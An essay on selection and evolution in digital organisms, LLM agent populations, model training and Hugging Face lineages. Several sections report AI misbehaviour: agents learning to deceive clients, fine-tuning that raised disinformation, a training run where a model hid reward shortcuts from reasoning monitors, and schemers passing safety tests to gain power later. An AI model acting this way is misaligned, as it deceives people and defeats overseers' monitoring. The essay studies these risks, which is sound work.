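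A program that gave the right answer for three random inputs had up to a 100 percent chance of running with a partner, compared with 30 percent for one that failed. But the system never copied programs itself, so a program that solved its task but couldn't copy itself would eventually be overwritten by one that could.

Copying and problem-solving both emerged over a million rounds, but the number of solved tasks fell as the first successful copiers spread. These programs used all 32 bytes to copy themselves, which left no room for arithmetic. Later copiers needed only a few bytes because they used a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and the number of solved tasks then grew.

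To see whether the tasks caused this change, Cicala and colleagues ran the same world without them. The compact copiers still took over, because they survived mutations better, but they took longer, even though every selected program in these runs got to interact. When the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction, programs evolved a longer copying loop, which consistently took over only when there were tasks to solve.

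Some programs also behaved differently under test, as Ofria's had. During the test, one storage location held the input, which was nonzero 15 times out of 16. The location always held zero when programs met a partner. The system penalised programs that took many steps in the test. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to use this location to stop early during the test, and some skipped their copying code. Conditional stopping became more common as the penalty increased. Copying during the test only wasted steps, so these programs weren't hiding anything harmful. Different behaviour under test can therefore reflect saved steps as well as evasion.

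Fewer runs solved the tasks when the copying method had to evolve. When the researchers made the system copy programs automatically, more than 96 percent of runs, on average, solved each quadratic task, compared with about 50 to 60 percent when copying had to evolve. For cubic tasks, the rates were 21 to 31 percent with automatic copying and 4 to 7 percent with evolved copying. A population that reproduces by itself has to use part of its limited space for reproduction, so anyone who only wants useful programs would do better to control the copying.

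### Tiny programs in closed worlds

Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions and the Z80 programs have 32 bytes, while a large language model has billions of weights. A random bit flip usually damages a program or does nothing, but a language model that rewrites a prompt normally produces another readable prompt. The experiments show that parasitism and test-dependent behaviour can evolve without a plan, but given these differences, how fast they evolved in the experiments is weak evidence of how fast they would evolve in AI systems.

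The worlds are also closed, in Tierra's case deliberately. Ray worried that evolving machine code could produce viruses that would be hard to eradicate, so his programs run only on a simulated computer and are just data to the real one. He also thought that ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it. The Z80 experiments weaken that argument, since they used a real processor's instructions. But they ran in a simulation where an address outside a program's small memory wrapped around to a valid one. On an ordinary computer, a similar mistake often crashes the program.

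Researchers could record nearly everything in these experiments. Tierra stored the parent of each new type of program that reproduced, and Lenski and colleagues could follow a complete line of 344 mutational steps. Very large simulations have to use compact ancestry tags instead. Even good records can be misleading, and Cicala and colleagues warn of this in their own data. Their labels showed which solved grid a lineage had last received material from, but the code that solved the next task might have come from an older ancestor or a later mutation.

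## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

In experiments with language-model agents, a language model usually writes the variants. Few of these variants fail, so a population can change a great deal within a few dozen rounds.

### Two markets and a neutral baseline

The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is the clearest case because agents could inherit only a system prompt. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in that prompt. Each run began with twenty variants of a two-sentence prompt about answering arithmetic questions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent worked on the same problem with five-digit numbers, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

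An agent started with 1,000 units of simulated money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The two markets charged for different things:

- The accuracy market fined an agent 500 units for each wrong answer. Writing was free.
- The token market charged one unit for each token an agent wrote, a token being a word or part of a word. Wrong answers carried no penalty.

The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. They then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the same language model rewrite its prompt "with variation", and started a new agent with the rewritten prompt. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model how the market paid. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned how to earn more.

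In the neutral baseline, which had no money, the researchers randomly chose which two agents to replace each round and which ones to copy. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral baseline | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

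The evolved prompts match these numbers. In the accuracy market they included "Double-check your calculations", and in the token market "Silence is mandatory".

In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with only about 19 agents replaced per run, less than one full turnover of the population. Harsh fines made this possible. An agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even, and one that was always wrong went bankrupt in its third round.

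### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell in the token market because more accurate agents tended to use more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, average accuracy and average token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral baseline, so selection did not create it. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, so prompts that discouraged writing saved money but led to fewer correct answers. The formula from population genetics describes this kind of correlated response.

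The evidence for the reverse effect is weaker. Token use rose in the accuracy market, but it also rose in the neutral baseline, and with ten runs each, the difference between 443 and 383 tokens could easily be chance. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three market changes to selection but leave open whether selection caused this one.

How far accuracy falls in such a market depends on the prices. By the last round, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. Fining agents in the token market about 337 units per wrong answer would have made the two types equally profitable. Withholding the 100-unit payment for wrong answers would not have been enough, because short answers would still have lost less money than long ones.

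The token market also narrowed the population's ancestry. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which happened in none of the neutral runs. On average, 1.3 of the twenty founding lineages survived in the token market, 5.1 in the accuracy market and 6.7 in the baseline. The token market and the baseline replaced about the same number of agents, so turnover doesn't explain the difference between them. The rule for choosing parents may explain part of it, because letting only five agents reproduce concentrates ancestry even if those five were just lucky.

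### What rewriting does without selection

The neutral population had no market, so a market cannot explain its rise from 38 to 67 percent. The rise could be chance. After correcting for twelve comparisons, Pilgrim and colleagues found an 11.7 percent probability of a shift at least this large if there were no real trend. But ten runs are too few to rule out that the model tends to write prompts that encourage more careful work.

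If that tendency is real, anyone who ran only the accuracy market would overestimate the market's effect. Accuracy rose by 29 points in the baseline and 57 in the market, so rewriting might account for up to half of the improvement. Its share is probably smaller, because the accuracy market involved fewer than half as many rewrites. In the token market, the same tendency would have worked against selection. Accuracy in that market ended 27 points below its starting level and 57 points below the baseline.

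Other experiments confirm that language models bias what they rewrite in particular directions. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models alter a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87 percent of 150 such chains, the program took fewer than 20 different structural forms. A conventional method that swapped in random pieces of code produced about 143 forms.

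The number of structural forms depended heavily on the instruction and the model. When Gurkan and colleagues asked one model for a program with "a small mutation", its chains averaged fewer than two forms, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Across models, the number ranged from 1 to 225. A neutral baseline must therefore use the same model and rewriting instruction as the experiment it accompanies, as the baseline in the market experiment did.

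In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each model in a chain rewrote the previous model's text, and properties such as positivity and difficulty moved towards stable values.

Drift can also make a population agree on something with no advantage. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o settle on a name for an object by interacting in pairs. Listeners learned from the names speakers happened to use, so an arbitrary early choice could spread. With eight agents and two possible names, "dog" and "cat", the winner varied from run to run. With 800 agents, "cat" won consistently, because the model's slight bias toward it outweighed chance.

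In a population of twenty, one run that ends in agreement is poor evidence of selection, and repeated runs are much better. In the market experiment, every accuracy-market run ended with higher accuracy than every token-market run. Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as one data point, because the agents within a run are related and so aren't independent evidence.

### Strategies passed on as advice

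An earlier experiment shows why a neutral baseline is needed, because it had none. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play the Donor Game, in which a donor gives up some of its money and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better by keeping its money while others donate. The same two agents never met twice, but a donor could see how the recipient had recently treated someone else.

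After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then entered, and each made its own strategy by modifying advice that contained the strategies and scores of all six survivors. Each new agent therefore had six parents. This continued for ten generations. The researchers defined fitness as money at the end of the game and told the agents that the best-performing half would survive. New agents could reason about what would win, so any change could come from planning as well as selection.

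Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, first-generation agents gave away at least 50 percent of their money on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to estimate that minimum.

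The Price equation helps separate the possible causes of changes in generosity. Its first term is positive when more generous agents are more likely to survive, which happened in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run. Its second term measures how new agents differ from their parents. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Both terms therefore tended to raise generosity in the Claude run and lower it in the GPT-4o run, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule out a bias in how the models altered the advice. Runs with randomly chosen survivors would have shown how much cooperation changed without selection.

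The strategies also became more elaborate, and selection can't explain all of that. One tenth-generation Claude strategy included a rule to donate more in the final 14 percent of rounds. Agents never knew how many rounds remained, so the rule could never take effect and couldn't have helped any agent survive. Either the model added it while rewriting, or it spread with other parts of a successful strategy.

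### Users who copy better-paid peers

In both of these experiments, the researchers decided which agents to remove. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead simulated 512 users who copy one another. Each user has an AI assistant and chooses which of three models to use and whether to tell it to be "Collective" or "Selfish". Other users can copy those two choices but not the assistant's exact strategy. The models wrote the strategies as computer code beforehand, and a user who switches gets a random strategy from the set that matches their new choices.

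In each generation, every user meets one random peer and copies that peer's choices with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(peer's payoff − own payoff)))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. The researchers set both this rule and the games that determine the payoffs. Users copy an equally paid peer half the time and a peer with the largest possible lead 73 percent of the time, so much of the copying is random. Even so, a consistent payoff lead of 0.1 gives a choice an advantage of about 5 percent per generation, which would take it from 10 to 90 percent of users in about 90 generations. The simulations ran for 2,000.

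The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64. In the public goods game, the group shares double what its members contribute. In the collective risk game, disaster follows unless at least half contribute. In the common resource game, heavy use destroys a shared stock. Welfare in the table is the group's total payoff, scaled from the worst possible result to the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
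|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, the incentive to be selfish grows with the size of the group. A player who contributes one unit gets back two units divided by the number of players, for a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues report no run without selection, but drift alone would leave the Collective share at 50 percent on average, because random changes were equally likely to turn Collective users Selfish or Selfish users Collective. All three results for large groups are far below 50 percent. The share in the common resource game was 56 percent, only slightly above it, and selection there acted mainly on the choice of model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended up with 84 percent of the users, about half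 of them Selfish. Its Selfish strategies used the resource with enough restraint to keep welfare high, so the label "Selfish" does not reliably describe behaviour.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, got a more hopeful result with twelve agents. Pairs of agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Each agent's attitude was aggressive, cooperative or neither, and the simulation copied attitudes according to payoff until one took over. The strategies came from four models, each with three styles of prompt. When the attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

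Here too, the expected result under drift is known in advance. Each attitude would take over in a share of runs equal to its starting share of the population. Cooperation won 70 percent of runs in one combination, far above the 33 percent expected under drift. The highest figure for aggression, 77 percent of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, is less alarming because aggressive agents started as two-thirds of the population and would have won about 67 percent of runs under drift.

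Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether population size or the method of copying explains the conflict with Willis and colleagues' results. Another likely cause is the difference between the games. An agent that plays one partner repeatedly can punish that partner for cheating, but an agent in an anonymous group of 64 can only stop contributing, which hurts cooperators as much as cheats.

### Agents that change without selection

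Some studies use the word "evolution" for changes within individual agents. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After one bidding session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

This made the agents much more successful. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent. The agents already lied often, so lying more often probably explains little of the gain, although lying more skilfully could explain more. Agents could also win when the researchers steered them towards honesty. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but it still made deceptive claims in about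 40 percent of its turns.

Ying and colleagues removed no losing agents and copied no winners. Every agent therefore left exactly one successor, so the first term of the Price equation is zero and all the change comes from the second. In their "neutral" condition, agents rewrote their instructions without guidance about honesty but were still trying to win, so it is not a neutral baseline.

The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means one that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly the whole population uses it. A single rewrite can't test this. The researchers would have to place a few honest agents among many deceptive ones, copy the winners for many generations, and see whether honesty spread.

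El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed models' weights instead of their instructions. Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred.

Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. With one training method, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for a model from the Qwen family but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for the other model, Llama. The training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

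The audience selected among messages, but each model had one trained successor per method regardless of how popular its messages were, so no model displaced another. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A neutral baseline, with another copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, would have shown how much of the harm came from the audience's preferences and how much from fine-tuning itself.

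Learning and selection can easily combine. If the insurance firm let its agents rewrite their own instructions and then copied the best earners, the agents would produce new forms of deception and the firm's copying would spread them. Distinguishing the effects of learning from those of selection would require records of both the rewriting and the copying.

### From simulated markets to real ones

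Pilgrim and colleagues showed that selection can change behaviour that no agent intends and no one rewards. Their results don't show how strong such selection is in real markets, because they chose the prices themselves. They also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot, and tested only one model on one kind of task.

Prices in the token market were extreme, and at the start a typical agent spent three times its income on tokens. If each token had cost a hundredth of a unit, the same agent would have kept 97 of every 100 units it earned. No agent would have gone bankrupt, so no prompt would have been replaced, and accuracy would have stayed near 37 percent. A real firm might still close its less profitable agents, as the insurance firm does, so the strength of selection would depend on how firms decide which agents to close and which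 to copy.

Pilgrim and colleagues expect inaccurate agents to do badly where buyers can verify answers, but note that in some fields buyers can't or don't. The simulated markets had no customers who could complain or go elsewhere.

Selection on earnings also requires some agents to earn enough to survive. *OpenLife* (2026) gave autonomous agents a budget of 600 dollars each and let them operate in the open world until the money ran out. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying each agent a basic income of 15 dollars a day. An agent's survival then no longer depended on what it earned.

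## Evidence from AI training and automated development

The agents in those experiments ran on already trained models. Training changes a model's behaviour far more than a new prompt does, but most of this change doesn't come from selection.

### Adjusting one set of weights

Gradient descent, the standard training method, works on a single set of weights. The algorithm shows the model some examples, measures the error in its output, and calculates for every weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error. It then moves all the weights slightly and repeats the process many times:

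new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The gradient lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases, and η is a small step size. The method needs no population, because each version replaces the one before.

Selection has less information to work with, because the insurance firm's sales figures don't show which words of a prompt to change. The starting material also differs from anything in nature, since developers first train language models on a vast amount of human writing. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that this training plausibly gives the models human-like concepts such as honesty very early.

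Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely, looks more like selection. Suppose a sales model gives the price warning with probability p, and a single adjustable number controls p. An average training step raises the logarithm of the odds by

η × p(1 − p) × (reward with the warning − reward without it)

Under the selection equation, a constant advantage raises the logarithm of the odds by the same amount every generation, however rare the variant is. Here the logarithm of the odds rises 25 times less when p is 1 percent than when it is 50 percent, because the model rarely produces the warning. An action the model never takes doesn't become more likely, just as selection can't spread a prompt that nobody has written. The formula is only an illustration, because real models have billions of weights that affect many actions at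 once.

### Where selection enters

Selection can occur whenever developers choose among versions of a model. During training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and keep the ones that test well. They also choose training examples, prompts and which model to build the next one from. Outside developers make similar choices when they fine-tune public models.

Picking the best checkpoint only discards the others unless the developer builds the next version from it. Luck also affects the choice. If a developer tests many independent versions, and random error makes their scores vary as much as real differences in quality do, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average version is luck and would disappear on a fresh test.

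Training data can carry the results of selection from one version of a model to the next. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) gave a small open-weight model access to a simulated computer network and told it to free up storage space. The model wrote and ran code, and the system kept only the attempts that gained space. After collecting about 4,500 training examples, the researchers fine-tuned the model on them and ran the new version. They started each round of fine-tuning from the original weights, so later versions inherited only the training examples.

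In the lineage that kept all its data, the average space gained per run rose from 3.7 to 17 gigabytes after one round of retraining. It peaked at 28.7 gigabytes in the seventh version and was 23.8 in the thirteenth. The models also developed strategies nobody had asked for, such as making code fail on purpose to get an informative error message.

Dodgson and colleagues ran three lineages with different rules for reusing data, but they did not include a neutral baseline trained on randomly chosen attempts. Part of the gain might therefore come from training on any record of the network, however the attempts were chosen. They also argue that their design prevents models from optimising a stand-in for success, because only real storage counts. But they chose storage as the measure of success, and a model could gain storage while leaving the simulated network unusable.

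### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated the whole loop for coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The model's weights stay frozen, and only the program around it evolves.

1. Archive: the system starts with one simple agent and stores its working descendants.
2. Choice of parent: agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but each working child an agent already has lowers its chance. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
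3. Rewriting: the parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code.
4. Test: the system gives the child coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
5. Retention: the child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

A low score doesn't keep an agent out of the archive, so selection on scores acts mainly through the choice of parents. Even that choice doesn't always favour the best agent. If the chance of becoming a parent were exactly the score divided by the number of children, an agent that scored 30 percent and had one child would be more than twice as likely to be chosen as one that scored 50 percent and had four. This lets weaker lineages continue, and some may lead to better agents, much as some harmful mutations in Avida were steps towards EQU.

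Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work.

Luck can't explain the larger gain. If 80 agents each had a true success rate of 20 percent and were tested on only 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically score about 33 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which each agent was built from the latest one, and it did worse. That version removed both the archive and the choice of parents by score, so isolating the effect of selection would require keeping the archive and choosing parents at random.

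Zhang and colleagues set the fitness rule by choosing the benchmarks and writing the rules for picking parents and keeping children, and the agents couldn't change any of these. Boudry therefore counts the system as domestication, while Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. The design also assumes that agents that get better at coding tests also get better at improving themselves. Where that assumption fails, the loop still selects for high test scores.

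### Unintended changes in self-modifying agents

Other agents modify themselves while in use. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which feedback guides the changes, the changes last beyond one session, and the agent decides when and what to change. An agent that only stores every conversation doesn't qualify, because nothing steers its memory towards better performance.

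The review credits Shao and colleagues with the first experimental evidence that such agents can "misevolve", or develop unsafe behaviour as they accumulate experience without guidance. Lin and colleagues describe how such behaviour could persist. If an agent writes a tool that is both useful and dangerous, the tool stays in the library because it is useful, and later versions inherit the danger as a correlated trait.

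Lin and colleagues also planted 40 harmful inputs in Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification, and all 40 persisted. People designed these inputs, so the test shows how well such a system retains harmful changes but not how often they arise by themselves.

According to the review, changes to a model's weights are especially hard to undo because nobody can precisely remove a particular change. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

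### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same design with small open-weight models:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love cats."
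2. Have it write sequences of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of these outputs without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Although the student has seen only numbers, it names cats more often than the original model does. Blank and colleagues traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's internal activity. The prompt about cats shifts the teacher in one direction, which leaves slight traces in everything the teacher writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires nearly the same shift. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher as it wrote, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Cancelling the shift in a student that was already trained removed more than half of the preference.

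The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Different models represent concepts differently, so a shift that produces a love of cats in one does not do so in another. Blank and colleagues tested this with models from two families, Qwen and OLMo. Applying a model's own shift improved its predictions of numbers from a teacher of the same kind, but applying OLMo's shift worsened predictions of Qwen's numbers.

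Some traits don't pass on even between identical models. In Qwen, the shifts for four of the 16 animals tested (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't produce the preference directly, and students didn't learn these preferences either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

Researchers disagree about how far this extends to ordinary training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, many models would still be exposed, because LoRA is a popular way to adapt public models.

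Subliminal learning is a form of heredity, not selection, but selection could spread traits through it. If developers often choose one teacher because it is good at mathematics, its unrelated quirks could spread to many students, and anyone reading the training data would see only mathematics. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods for finding the affected part of a dataset. Another defence compares several datasets for the same task and can keep a trait from showing if only a minority of them carry it, but it doesn't stop a student from learning the trait from an individual dataset that does.

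### A penalty that drove shortcuts out of view

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

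| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the reasoning | Down 61 percent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26 percent |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2 to 36.4 percent |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 1,260 shortcuts at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

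In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though there was only one run of each kind. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The change came from learning within one model. If a developer repeatedly kept the checkpoints whose reasoning looked cleanest, selection could produce a similar result, as it did with Ofria's test in Avida.

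Ordinary training may also make written reasoning less reliable. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Such control can go unnoticed for months. Cheng reports that, as of October 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any other model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

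### Predicting motives from what training retains

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) propose a general way to predict what will drive a model's behaviour. They start from "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that affect its actions. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it. They say training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence. This meaning of selection is looser than the biological one, because patterns inside one set of weights don't leave copies.

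The method is to draw a diagram of what causes a pattern to keep its influence until the model is in use, and then ask which motivations would lead to those causes. In their example, a coding agent earns reward by passing tests and by pleasing a second model that grades its work. Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers aim for the reward itself, or for something close to it, such as keeping their influence.
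- Schemers want something they can get only once they are in use, such as long-term power, so they behave well in training to get there.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower aims and habits that together earn the full reward.

The motivation the developers intended may not be one that training rewards most. If some tests are faulty, an agent that aims only to write correct code will earn less reward than one that also satisfies the faulty tests.

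The outcome also depends on which motivations the model is likely to have before the rewards take effect. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior belief with new evidence. Suppose helpfulness starts with 20 times as much influence as reward-seeking, and each round of training shifts the ratio by 5 percent towards reward-seeking. After 20 rounds, helpfulness would still have more than seven times as much influence, and the two would become equal after about 61 rounds.

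Testing before release adds a second pressure, which can work against the first. Developers can offer a model high reward for something harmful and see whether it accepts. A pure reward-seeker will accept, and the developers can then retrain or drop it, but a schemer that recognises the test will refuse. Repeated testing could therefore remove reward-seekers and leave capable schemers, unless the schemers misjudge which situations are tests.

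Mallen and Shlegeris describe their work as mostly a repackaging of existing ideas, and they report no new experiments. The model has several important limits:

- It ignores the order of events. If training penalises a crude shortcut early on, a model may never try a subtler version that would have paid off. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the shortcuts that their rewards favour.
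- It leaves out reflection, in which an AI reasons about its own aims and changes them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, calls this the most important omission.
- Its basic version stops at release. If all running copies of a model share a memory, notes can spread among them and change their behaviour without any further training. Mallen and Shlegeris think this kind of cultural selection helps explain why the chatbot Grok adopted a "MechaHitler" persona.
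- It doesn't say which of the three kinds will win. The essay notes that there are far more possible schemers than fitness-seekers, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming. A commenter objected that such counts are no guide without knowing which motivations neural networks tend to learn.

Records of good behaviour in training can't settle that last dispute, because all three kinds would produce the same records. Researchers would need to put models in situations where the motivations lead to different actions, such as an offer of reward for causing harm, without the models being able to tell that they are being tested.

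## Records of public model and software repositories

Outside developers who adapt a public model often publish the result and name the model they started from. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, stores these declarations, so researchers can draw family trees of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws such trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site.

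The four kinds of descendant in their trees are fine-tuned models, merged models, quantized models (which store the same weights less precisely to save memory), and adapters (small sets of added weights).

### One family of 147 models

One tree starts with Granite 3.1, an IBM language model that had 146 descendants when Laufer and colleagues collected their data. Eighteen were its children, five of them fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children, so the other 128 models descend from those two. The tree spans five generations, while the deepest lineages on the site reach nearly 40.

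The tree can't establish that selection caused this lopsided growth, although it looks like selection. People rarely build on quantized models, so only five of the children were likely to have descendants, and two of those five could easily have outgrown the others by chance. The two may also have had better-known developers.

The ten largest model families grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A variant with a constant advantage follows such a curve as its share of a population rises. But a family's size would also level off if everyone who wanted to adapt the model had already done so.

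### Why siblings resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, the short structured descriptions that Hugging Face stores for every model. These include the model's task, licence, languages and software library. They counted the terms in each description, gave rare terms more weight, and scored how similar two descriptions were on a scale from 0 to 1.

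Fine-tuned models from one family were much more alike than models picked at random. But two children of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Suppose a parent's description has 20 terms, and four of them change in each child. If the changes are random, the siblings differ from each other in about seven terms, more than either differs from the parent. If the same four terms change in the same way in both children, the siblings match exactly. The result suggests that changes are frequent and similar across siblings.

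Some of those changes may come from how the repository records models. A fine-tuned model's metadata contain a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. If Laufer and colleagues left that tag in the text they compared, it would make siblings look more alike. The website may also have changed the questions on its forms between the parent's upload and the siblings', and the researchers acknowledge that changes to the site affect what developers report. They found the same overall pattern in model cards, the longer documents that describe models to users, but software generates part of many cards, and siblings can share that text too.

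The finding also describes large families better than small ones, because a parent with 500 children contributes 124,750 sibling pairs to the average, while 250 parents who each have two children contribute only 250 in total.

### Licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues then looked at individual traits. They use "drift" to mean a change that usually runs in one direction, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in population genetics.

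About 15 percent of child models had a different licence from their parent. The researchers found an order for the 20 most common licences in which 84 percent of the changes ran from an earlier licence to a later one. Restrictive licences from AI companies mostly came early in this order. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms. Some of these changes may violate the parent's licence.

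Child models also had fewer language tags than their parents, and the tags shifted strongly towards English. But developers choose these tags, and someone who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English text may list only English even though the model can still answer in French.

A parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

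### Unequal copying or changes made while copying?

Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits drive these trends. In the Price equation, such pressures could act through selection, meaning that some models are copied more than others, or through changes made during copying. The trends come from comparing each child model with its parent, so they measure only the changes made during copying.

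Changes made during copying can alter the makeup of a population without selection. Suppose every model has exactly one child. Restrictively licensed parents have a permissively licensed child 15 percent of the time, while permissively licensed parents have a restrictively licensed child 3 percent of the time. If 40 percent of models start with permissive licences, 48 percent will have them after one generation, and the share will eventually approach 83 percent.

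For documentation, the two terms may have opposite signs. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer model cards and more code examples. If popular models leave more descendants, selection favours longer cards while copying shortens them, as happened to the explanations in the insurance firm's prompts. But popular models do not necessarily leave more descendants, and developers may write longer cards because a model has become popular.

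The direction of a trend also depends on what researchers count. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted downloads and found that open-use licences made up about a tenth less of the total in 2025 than before. This is compatible with the trend from parent to child, because every child model counts equally in a family tree, however often it is downloaded. New base models with restrictive licences also keep arriving, and they can change the overall mix of licences whatever existing models pass on.

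Better records could help separate the possible causes of a trend:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Unequal copying | Among siblings, models with the trait leave more descendants |
| Developers' habits | The same developers make the same change to unrelated parents |
| Platform defaults | The trend jumps when a website or upload tool changes its forms |
| Chance | Separate families change in different directions |

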